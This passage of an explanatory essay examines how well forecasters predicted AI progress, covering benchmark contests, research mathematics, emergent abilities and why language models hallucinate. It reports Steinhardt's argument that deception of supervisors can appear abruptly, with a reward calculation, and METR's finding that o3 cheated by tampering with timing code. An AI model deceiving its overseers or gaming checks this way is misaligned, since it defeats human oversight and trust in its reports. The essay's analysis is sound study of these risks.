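The width of a forecast's range matters because researchers may find new methods that raise scores. Minerva combined more training on mathematical text with prompting the model to write out its steps and taking a vote among many answers to the same problem. Researchers published the last two methods only after Steinhardt's contest had closed, so no participant could have counted on them, but participants could have allowed for the chance that somebody would find a way to improve scores. Reasoning models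 had a similar effect in December 2024, when o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from about 2% to 24% a week after Cotra had registered a forecast for that test.

Wider ranges are less useful. Cotra's range for revenue will probably contain the outcome, but a company could not plan much around it because its upper end is five times its lower end.

Outdated starting figures are another cause of error, and one that is easier to fix. The survey's starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion used a number for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. In proportional terms, the old figure accounts for about half the miss, and faster growth than the median respondent expected accounts for the rest. Hypermind's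 forecasters made a similar mistake in 2022. Their median forecast for the MMLU score a year later was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had worked out that combining two published methods should already give about 74%.

### Whether forecasters improved or the questions became easier

Forecasts appear to have become much more accurate. In 2021, the gain forecasters predicted on MATH was 13% of the actual gain. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was 57% of the actual gain on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld and about 95% on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, and it was too high on SWE-bench Verified.

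Hypermind's forecasters were generalists, though, while AI Digest's readers follow AI closely and expected fast progress from the start. AI Digest's readers also had an easier task. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project reports that 275 of the 413 ranked forecasters made their predictions after OpenAI had announced o3. By then, the jump on FrontierMath had already happened, and going from 24% to 40% needed only continued progress. The SWE-bench Verified score was already 71.7%, which left little room for a large surprise.

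Progress was also steady in 2025, when reasoning models kept improving at roughly the rate they had set in late 2024. When the pace changed again in 2026, experienced forecasters who had done well the year before made forecasts that were too low. Cotra had come third in the 2025 survey, with forecasts that were too high on nearly every test. These results suggest that forecasters do well while methods are stable and badly when methods change. A fixed habit of underestimating AI would not easily explain Cotra's high forecasts in 2025.

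Some of the improvement may still reflect skill. Steinhardt's 2022 forecasts were better than his 2021 expectations partly because he had begun to list possible improvements and had practised setting wide ranges. Separating skill from luck would require following the same people through years of steady progress and years of sudden change. AI Digest repeated its survey in January 2026, before the latest acceleration became visible. Once the year is over, the forecasts of people who took part in both years will allow a first comparison.

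## Whether a new kind of ability can be named before it appears

Forecasters in the contests on test scores started from existing tests. In 2021 they had to guess how well a model would do at competition mathematics, but they did not have to think of mathematics as something a language model might do. Foreseeing a new kind of ability means thinking of it before there is a test for it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats both tasks as parts of one field, which runs from predicting whether a system will answer a single question correctly to anticipating what AI will be able to do several years ahead. Every prediction in that framework concerns an indicator, a measurable outcome such as accuracy or safety, which somebody has to choose first.

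A general warning is too vague to count as foresight because, unlike a claim about a particular ability, it can hardly turn out wrong. For example, Steinhardt (2021) correctly argued in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* that machine-learning systems can quickly change to look different.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but it could learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning.

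OpenAI researchers came close to naming in-context learning in 2019, the year before GPT-3. They speculated in their GPT-2 paper that a large enough language model would begin to infer and carry out tasks demonstrated in text, because doing so would help it predict the text. GPT-2 could already do this a little. When given example pairs of English and French sentences, it translated new ones, but poorly. Brown and colleagues then presented GPT-3 partly as a test of whether in-context learning would improve with scale.

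The people building the models had therefore identified the ability and given a plausible reason for it. They had already seen a weak version, so they only had to predict that it would grow, which is easier than imagining a new ability. They did not specify a model size or list any tasks, so nobody could have predicted from their speculation that GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers.

People who see an early version of an ability may not take it seriously. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini recalls that a model with 540 billion parameters that could explain jokes was dismissed as cute but not useful. Carlini now relies on language models at work and admits to having been "very wrong" about their potential five years earlier.

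### Step-by-step reasoning

Planned Obsolescence recounts that the researchers who created the MATH test noticed in 2021 that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size. They concluded that, if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms. They were right, but they did not identify what the improvement would be. Minerva reached 50% in 2022 partly by writing out its steps before answering.

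Writing out steps also had a precedent in 2017, when researchers at DeepMind and Oxford trained a network to show its working on algebra problems. In 2022, researchers discovered that a large general-purpose model could do this if the prompt showed it how. Writing out steps helped only large models. Steinhardt (2023), in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, suggests that small ones make mistakes along the way that disrupt their later steps.

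Forecasters had better clues to the next stage, in which developers trained models to reason by reinforcement learning. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues had a model write solutions, kept those that reached the right answer and added them to its training data. Steinhardt described this method in early 2023 and pointed out that the model still learns to predict the next token, but from tokens selected for the outcome they lead to. He thought this could teach a model to plan. OpenAI released its first reasoning models about a year and a half later.

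That is a good description of the mechanism, written well in advance. However, Steinhardt was worried about models pursuing long-term goals and did not forecast a jump in mathematics or programming. Later in 2023, in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, he listed better step-by-step reasoning among several easy ways to improve at mathematics. The appendix also estimates the computation needed for a related method, in which a developer generates 32 chains of reasoning per question and trains on about five of them. Each training update then takes about 2.8 times as much computation as usual.

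In the same year, Planned Obsolescence predicted that training runs costing over a billion dollars would probably bring another qualitative leap. Much of the leap in 2024 came from reinforcement learning instead.

### Research mathematics

Mathematicians' unsolved problems were a test of whether a machine could prove new theorems long before any model could attempt them. The problems are public, and others can check a proof. *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* introduces a benchmark that Epoch AI made from such problems. The idea that a machine might prove a famous theorem was already familiar, so people disagreed about when it would happen and whether language models could do it at all.

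Much of the forecasting concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and of which people had solved one. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve another or give substantial help. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers from 277 experts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

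The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The press later identified it as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Some optimists also pointed to gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sceptics replied that an Olympiad problem takes a gifted student an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can occupy a mathematician for a whole career. Several thought that language models could not produce the creativity needed and that researchers would need an entirely new design. In June 2025 the president of the Clay institute had said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

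Results then came quickly:

- In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved.
- In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) notes that the question had been open for roughly 90 years.
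- In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. That month it also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which sets limits on how well any fast algorithm can approximate the best solution to many problems. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).
- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

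Hassabis's date was off by about two months, and the press named the right problem, though a different company solved it. This is the best advance statement in the case, but it was an insider's report on work in progress, which is a different kind of evidence from an outsider's forecast.

The panel's percentages are harder to judge because of a rule about what counts as a solution. The Clay institute accepts a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. LEAP adopted the institute's decision as its standard, so a proof from September 2026 cannot count before September 2028. The answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no, and 10% was too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he read the rule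 and gave 2%. For 2030 he gave 40%, about twice the panel's median, mainly because he took Hassabis seriously.

Some experts may have given low figures for 2030 because of the same rule, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what they thought AI could do. Their written reasons show this more clearly. Those who wrote that language models could not do such work were wrong, unless thousands of cooperating copies of a model count as a new design.

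Forecasters kept underestimating the pace of progress after the first results. Williams reports that superforecasters on the panel gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the six open Millennium problems had been resolved, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six. The agents worked for about 88 hours. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." If the developers could not predict what their own model would do, outsiders were unlikely to predict the month of a result.

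The scoring also depends on how much of the work the AI did. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asked about a system "operating independently" with a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and about a one in four chance before 2030. The Riemann proof would not qualify. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, forecasters will have underestimated what mathematicians could do without AI, as well as what AI could do.

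### Two rules for finding candidates

Steinhardt has made the most systematic attempt to name abilities in advance. He had argued in an earlier essay that extending trends undermines itself as a method, because one of the trends is that surprising new behaviour keeps appearing. In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* he offers two rules for predicting it:

1. If an ability would lower a model's training loss, and current models lack it, it will probably appear later.
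2. As models grow and train on more and better data, complicated strategies tend to replace simple ones.

The first rule fits in-context learning, since a model that identifies the task can better predict what comes next. It also fits arithmetic, because some of the training text contains sums. Steinhardt concedes that it fits step-by-step reasoning less clearly. He explains that case by the second rule, because answering directly works best for small models and reasoning works best for large ones. All of these explanations came after the abilities had appeared, and a rule devised with the examples in view ought to fit them.

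He then used the rules to name two abilities that worried him. One was deception, which he defined as misleading a human supervisor because it earns at least as much reward as doing the task. This definition does not require intent. The other was optimisation, which means choosing among many possible actions based on their long-term consequences. He thought it more than 50% likely that both would lead future models to reward hacking, which is getting a high reward without doing what the developers wanted.

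He also argued that blatant deception could appear abruptly. Suppose supervisors rate an honest answer 6 out of 7, a successful deception 6.5 and a caught deception 1. If a deception succeeds with probability p, its average rating is 6.5p + (1 − p), which exceeds 6 only when p is above 91%. A model therefore has no incentive to deceive if it would succeed 90% of the time, but has an incentive to deceive every time if it would succeed 92% of the time. In practice the chance of success varies from question to question, which makes the change more gradual, though it could still be steep.

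*Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues instead that people will see deliberate deception coming well in advance. It compares AI to children, whose first attempts at deception are hilariously bad. Steinhardt's examples partly support this, because he found mild forms of deception in the models of the time, such as chatbots that falsely claimed to have no opinions. But his calculation applies to heavily penalized deception, where a model might show no clumsy early attempts.

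The prediction about reward hacking came true. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on its tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed its program. It is less clear how much the two rules helped, because Steinhardt also cited experiments from 2022 in which systems already hacked their rewards, and did so more with more training. Extending that trend would have led to the same prediction.

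### A description of a model in 2030

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* is more specific. Steinhardt measured past rates of improvement, extended them to 2030 and described the resulting system, often giving a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the true value. Many of his predictions can already be compared with the models of late 2026.

| Forecast for 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
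|---|---|
| Better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems (50%) | Probably reached |
| Superhuman at programming | Partly reached: models often complete very large tasks if the results are easy to check |
| Superhuman at hacking | Partly reached: a real jump in exploiting known flaws, less clear for finding new ones |
| Five times human thinking speed (range 0.5 to 20) | Reached in at least one project |
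| Works for several human-equivalent days before it needs help | Close in software: a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February, probably longer since |
| Runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up, while people give direction | Broadly right, and METR thinks AI help is already speeding up research at Anthropic |
| Builds a scale-model Ferrari without help (40%) | Open |

The speed in the table comes from OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. The Pioneer reports that the agents produced about 130 billion tokens in about 88 hours, with at most 10,000 running at once. Each running agent therefore averaged at least about 2,460 tokens a minute. Steinhardt put human thinking at 500 tokens a minute, about a fifth of that rate or less. At 500 tokens a minute, one person would need roughly 500 years of nonstop thinking to produce as many tokens as the agents did.

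Most of the abilities arrived early, and for partly different reasons than he gave. He estimated that the developer of a 2030 model would have enough computing power to run copies of it for 1.8 million years of human-speed work. This assumed a training run of about 10^28 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a hundredth as many, so better methods seem to have produced much of what he expected from more computation. One commenter had pointed out a related problem. If a 2030 model would greatly speed up AI research, a 2027 model would speed it up somewhat, so the 2030 abilities would arrive before 2030.

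The essay did much better than the contests of 2021, but it mostly extended existing tests and skills. Its boldest suggestion was that models trained on unfamiliar data, such as astronomical images, network traffic or brain scans, might form concepts that people lack. That would be a new kind of ability, but it is also the hardest suggestion to grade, because the essay gives no test or probability for it.

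### Surveys, long lists and loose dates

Surveys of milestones fall between the two kinds of forecast, because the questions list the abilities and the experts only supply the dates. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran such surveys of machine-learning researchers in 2016 and 2022, asking about skills such as translating as well as a fluent speaker or proving new theorems. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 answers were reasonably well calibrated overall, but progress in games and robotics came later than the researchers expected, and progress in language and programming came earlier.

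The 2022 survey took place a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its answers were less accurate. Experts expected it to take years for a system to write a high-school history essay, or to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. Models did both within months. The survey had named these abilities in advance, but the experts still got the dates badly wrong, so thinking of an ability is evidently not the only difficulty in predicting it.

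Reasoning from loss and reward has produced good candidates. OpenAI's researchers used it to anticipate in-context learning, and Steinhardt used it to anticipate reward hacking. A developer who took either argument seriously could have built a test before the ability became important, without knowing when it would arrive. For a harmful ability, having a test ready early may be enough to justify the effort.

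The first rule is weak because it excludes very little. People write about almost everything they can do, so almost any human skill would help a model to predict some text. The rule also doesn't predict the order in which abilities will appear, and Steinhardt allows that loss may stop falling before a given ability appears, or that models may reduce it in some other way. A long list of predictions is also bound to include some successes eventually. Suppose someone names 20 abilities, each with a 30% chance of appearing within five years. On average, six will appear, and if the chances are independent, the chance that at least one will is over 99.9%. Readers who remember only the successes will overestimate the author's skill at forecasting.

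The Riemann hypothesis is an example. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who said after the proof that people had named this result in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did describe a machine that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to finish the job. But Bostrom was illustrating how a harmless goal could lead to catastrophe, and he gave no date or probability. Steinhardt's forecast about theorems is easier to check. He proposed drawing five theorem statements at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* and giving them to a model and to the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego. He gave a 50% chance that a 2030 model would prove more of them than the median professor, and prove them faster than most.

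## Why fluent models state falsehoods, and whether this was foreseeable

Most researchers call confabulation "hallucination". Confabulation was easier to foresee than the abilities in the previous section, because programs that translated or summarised text were already doing it several years before ChatGPT. People disagreed about whether larger models would still do it.

### Fluent errors in translation and summaries

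Until about 2016, the leading translation programs pieced sentences together from stored phrases. Neural networks then replaced them and produced much smoother text. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared the two kinds of program on German and English, training each on one kind of text, such as medical documents or the Koran, and testing it on another. Given "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), a phrase-based program trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", an obvious failure. A neural program trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", which is good English but unrelated to the original. In another sentence, the police closed in on a man. The phrase-based program left the unfamiliar German verb untranslated, while the neural one wrote that the police "stabbed him". Koehn and Knowles warned that such output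 would mislead people who rely on machine translation for the gist of a text.

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, found that many common types of neural translation model produced some translations "completely untethered from the source material". Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, reported that on unfamiliar kinds of text, older programs mostly conveyed the meaning in clumsy language, while neural ones mostly wrote fluently but failed to convey the meaning.

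Programs that summarise text had the same fault. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support. Most of this unsupported content was new information, and over 90% of the new information was wrong. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A program summarised it by saying that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor.

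Maynez and colleagues pointed to two causes in the training. The training rewarded a program for matching a journalist's summary word by word, whether or not the article supported the words. The journalists had also added true background from their own knowledge, so the programs learned to add background without having that knowledge.

ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that a summary full of invented content can still score high, so someone who followed only the scores would have missed the problem. People who read the summaries could also miss errors. In *FEQA* (2020), human checkers agreed less about errors in heavily reworded summaries than in ones that stayed close to the original, which suggests that errors are harder to spot when the wording changes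 more.

These studies also gave some reason for optimism. Koehn and Knowles's English–Spanish system produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the original sentence when trained on about 0.1% of their data, but translated the same sentence correctly when trained on about 3%. Maynez and colleagues found that a program pretrained on a large body of text was more faithful than the others, and that more of its additions were true.

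### The argument over whether scale would help

GPT-3 brought the question to a wider public in 2020. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020), two critics of the technology, gave the model a story in which a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." When they turned the story into a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, it correctly chose "safe". They objected that nobody could know in advance which wording would work, and they expected more data to make such models more fluent but not more trustworthy. A colleague compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know.

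Marcus and Davis designed their examples to be hard and dropped the ones that AI Dungeon, a game built on GPT-3, handled sensibly. So the examples show that GPT-3 could fail badly, but not how often it did.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, replied that the mistakes were linguistic ones that "just happen to correspond to factual errors". He proposed giving GPT-3 "another order of magnitude more data". This was reasonable in 2020, since more data had fixed many linguistic mistakes before.

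Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that part of the danger comes from how readers interpret text. People automatically assume that someone meant something by what they read, even when a program wrote it. Fluent text therefore seems to come from a person who can answer for its truth, even though there is no such person. Bender and colleagues cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 because Facebook had translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020) had already connected GPT-3 with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth.

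The disagreement continued after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 Bender told a reporter, "This isn't fixable." Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) reported a former Google researcher's opposite forecast. Traders on the play-money market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* at one point put the chance at 8%. "Solvable" is a weaker claim than "solved", but the problem remained after a year. In May 2025, the computer scientist Adam Kalai asked a leading open model, DeepSeek-V3, for his own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

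### Larger models and popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provided the clearest early evidence that larger models might state more falsehoods. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, while the model with 175 billion parameters answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

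The best model tested on TruthfulQA answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. In most model families, the largest models were the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful, and small models gave more uninformative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where they could not avoid answering.

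Lin and colleagues also dropped questions that the largest version of GPT-3 consistently got right, which made the test harder for GPT-3 than for other models. This cannot explain the whole trend, since GPT-Neo/J showed it too and its answers were not used to choose the questions. As another check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these questions.

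TruthfulQA distinguishes two causes of false answers. One is that the model has not learned a task well enough, as when GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 (it is 152,643). The paper predicts that such errors will become rarer with scale. The other is that people often write false things, such as superstitions, so a model that repeats them may be predicting its training text correctly. The paper calls these answers imitative falsehoods and predicts that they will become more common as models get better at prediction. It considers a dramatic improvement in GPT-3's benchmark score unlikely even if the model were made five times larger, and recommends fine-tuning instead.

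Evidence against the prediction about imitative falsehoods soon appeared. Hoffmann and colleagues reported in 2022 that Chinchilla scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA without worked examples, compared with 29.5% for Gopher. Chinchilla was better at predicting text, so by this reasoning it should have repeated more misconceptions. They concluded that better modelling of the training text could by itself bring large improvements. One possible reason is that web pages also contain many corrections of popular myths. The downward trend in scores did not last, as with several tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. The advice about fine-tuning was better supported, since post-training has reduced the number of common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that models repeat.

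### Why grammar is easier to learn than dates

Some of the falsehoods a model states are misconceptions that appear many times in its training text. A wrong birthday has a different cause, since the correct date may have appeared in that text once or not at all.

Nearly every sentence gives a model practice in grammar, and a model that got grammar wrong would lose accuracy everywhere. A rare fact hardly affects the average loss, just as learning to do sums hardly affected it in the earlier example. Suppose a 500-token obituary gives a birthday as a single token, and the model, having no idea which date is right, spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Its loss on that token is 5.9 nats, which adds only 0.012 nats to the average for the obituary.

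Spreading the probability over many dates is right for predicting text. But when the model generates text, the program has to pick one token, so it prints a particular date in the same confident form as the dates in real obituaries. The sentence shows none of the uncertainty that was in the model's probabilities. Obituary writers also rarely say they don't know when someone was born, so the training data contains few examples of admitting ignorance at that point.

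### From judging statements to writing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) made this reasoning precise. It starts from the idea that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, so a model that can't tell them apart will write some false ones.

They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the items are statements from the training text, all of which they assume to be true. The other half are plausible errors, picked at random. A language model can take the test without further training, by labelling a statement valid if it gives the statement more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

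err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes.
- err_iiv is the share of items that it labels wrongly on the Is-It-Valid test.
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible errors. The cut-off on the test is a probability of 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives more than 1/|E|. δ is the difference between how often the model produces statements from this group and how often they occur in the training text.

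The proof takes four steps:

1. Because the test is half valid statements and half errors, 2·err_iiv is the sum of two shares: the share of the training text that the model rates too low, and the share of all errors that it rates too high.
2. The model gives each error that it rates too high a probability of more than 1/|E|. It therefore produces those errors at least as often as their share of all errors.
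3. The training text that the model rates too low leaves some probability unaccounted for. Apart from a difference of at most δ, the model must give this probability to statements below the cut-off.
4. The valid statements below the cut-off can take up at most |V|/|E| of it, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

Suppose a model has no information about anyone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Every statement falls below the cut-off, so the model labels them all invalid and gets half of the test wrong. δ is zero because no statement is above the cut-off. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the true error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

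### Facts that appear only once

Real models get some birthdays right and others wrong. Kalai and colleagues analyze this case using the singleton rate, the share of statements in the training data whose fact appears only once there. They prove that, for facts with no pattern behind them, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least about as high as the singleton rate. Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version in 2024, which did not cover users' questions or answers such as "I don't know".

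Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. If we cover one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that no other statement gives that person's birthday. If new questions arise in the same way as the statements, about 20% of them will concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. The model has a one in 365 chance of guessing each of these correctly, so it will get about 19.9% of all the questions wrong.

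Singletons are used to estimate how much the training text leaves out. Alan Turing devised this method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The errors do not occur on the singletons themselves, since a large model may well remember a date it has seen once.

The exact theorem subtracts some allowances from the singleton rate:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training statements. The result holds with probability at least 99%. In the example, the allowances are 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18.0% of the questions wrong. With only a million training statements, this minimum error rate falls to 7.7%.

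The 20% must be a share of statements, not of people. If 20% of people appear once and the rest appear ten times each, those who appear once account for only 2.4% of the statements. Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely make mistakes about facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a larger model trained on the same text cannot get below it while staying calibrated. More text would help only if it repeated rare facts faster than it introduced new ones. But the bound applies only to arbitrary facts. Spelling has a pattern, so a better model can learn it. When asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered 2 or 3, while R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1.

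### How a model can avoid the bound

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text is free of errors and that each fact has only one wording, so they expect real models to do worse than their bound. The argument does not depend on transformers or on predicting one token at a time.

The important assumption is that the model is calibrated. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. If the training text gives a date 99% of the time and admits ignorance 1% of the time, this model's δ is 0.99, and the bound falls to zero or below. But such a model would predict text very badly. Pretraining discourages a large δ because, if a model gives too much probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling all those probabilities down lowers its loss.

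Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They describe a simple system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it has little use beyond those questions and sums.

Theorists who start from different assumptions reach different conclusions. One line of work, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan began in 2024, ignores probabilities. An algorithm sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. If the possible languages can be put in a numbered list, some algorithm will make only a finite number of errors, though nobody can say in advance when it will make the last one. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies collections too large for such a list. For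 every error rate above zero, it constructs a collection that an algorithm can handle at that rate but not at any lower rate. Suzuki's *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* argues that inevitability in theory cannot explain the errors people meet in practice. None of this work contradicts the singleton result, which concerns models that imitate the frequencies of their training text.

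### Why post-training keeps the habit of guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, since its aim is no longer to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to do so because of how researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero.

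Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each answers 70 correctly and would have a 20% chance of guessing right on each of the other 30. The first model responds "I don't know" to those 30 and scores 70. The second guesses and scores about 76, with about 24 wrong answers. A company that chooses between versions of its model by this score will pick the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and under its guidelines "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

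They propose to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability q, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. So answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

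| Threshold (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. With a threshold of 0.5, the guessing model in the earlier example would score 52, and the honest model would still score 70.

Some school examinations and specialised hallucination tests have penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to do so too, because developers compete on those. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if a model that did well on it fell behind on all the others. Letting models search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since guessing still raises scores when the search finds nothing.

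Kalai and colleagues prove algebraically that the tests reward guessing, but their claim about what developers do is less certain. They did not train models under the two grading rules and compare the results, so they have not measured how much of the problem comes from grading. During training, developers can also reward models for admitting ignorance, whatever the public tests reward.

### How much of this was foreseeable

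Researchers clearly predicted that fluent models would state falsehoods. By 2017 Koehn and Knowles had described fluent output that was wrong and would mislead people. Their work gave readers good reason to expect the same from chatbots, such as the assistant that invented incidents involving other companies' AI systems. Marcus and Davis were also right that more data alone would not make such models trustworthy. But their claim that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more" is hard to reconcile with later language models that prove major theorems.

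Someone could also have worked out a reason to doubt that scale would cure the problem. Turing's estimate had been in print since 1953, and statisticians had studied calibration for decades. Before ChatGPT, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt came close in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, which linked some false translations to Vitaly Feldman's theory that networks must memorise rare examples to do well. But Kalai and Vempala published their bound only in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

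A forecaster who had the bound in 2020 would still have needed to know what share of facts appeared only once in the training text. The bound would then have given a minimum error rate for a base model, and only on arbitrary facts. It would not have predicted how often a finished chatbot makes things up, which depends on how developers train it to handle uncertainty.

People's reactions were harder to foresee. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people a series of machine translations, each followed by a correct human one. Some saw a clumsy translation among the good ones, and others saw a fluent translation with the wrong meaning. People reacted strongly to the clumsy language and cared much less about the wrong meaning. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading translation to damage trust more, because its readers would learn that it had fooled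 them. The study was a small pilot with only one bad translation of each kind, but it was an early sign that people might forgive a fluent program for being wrong.

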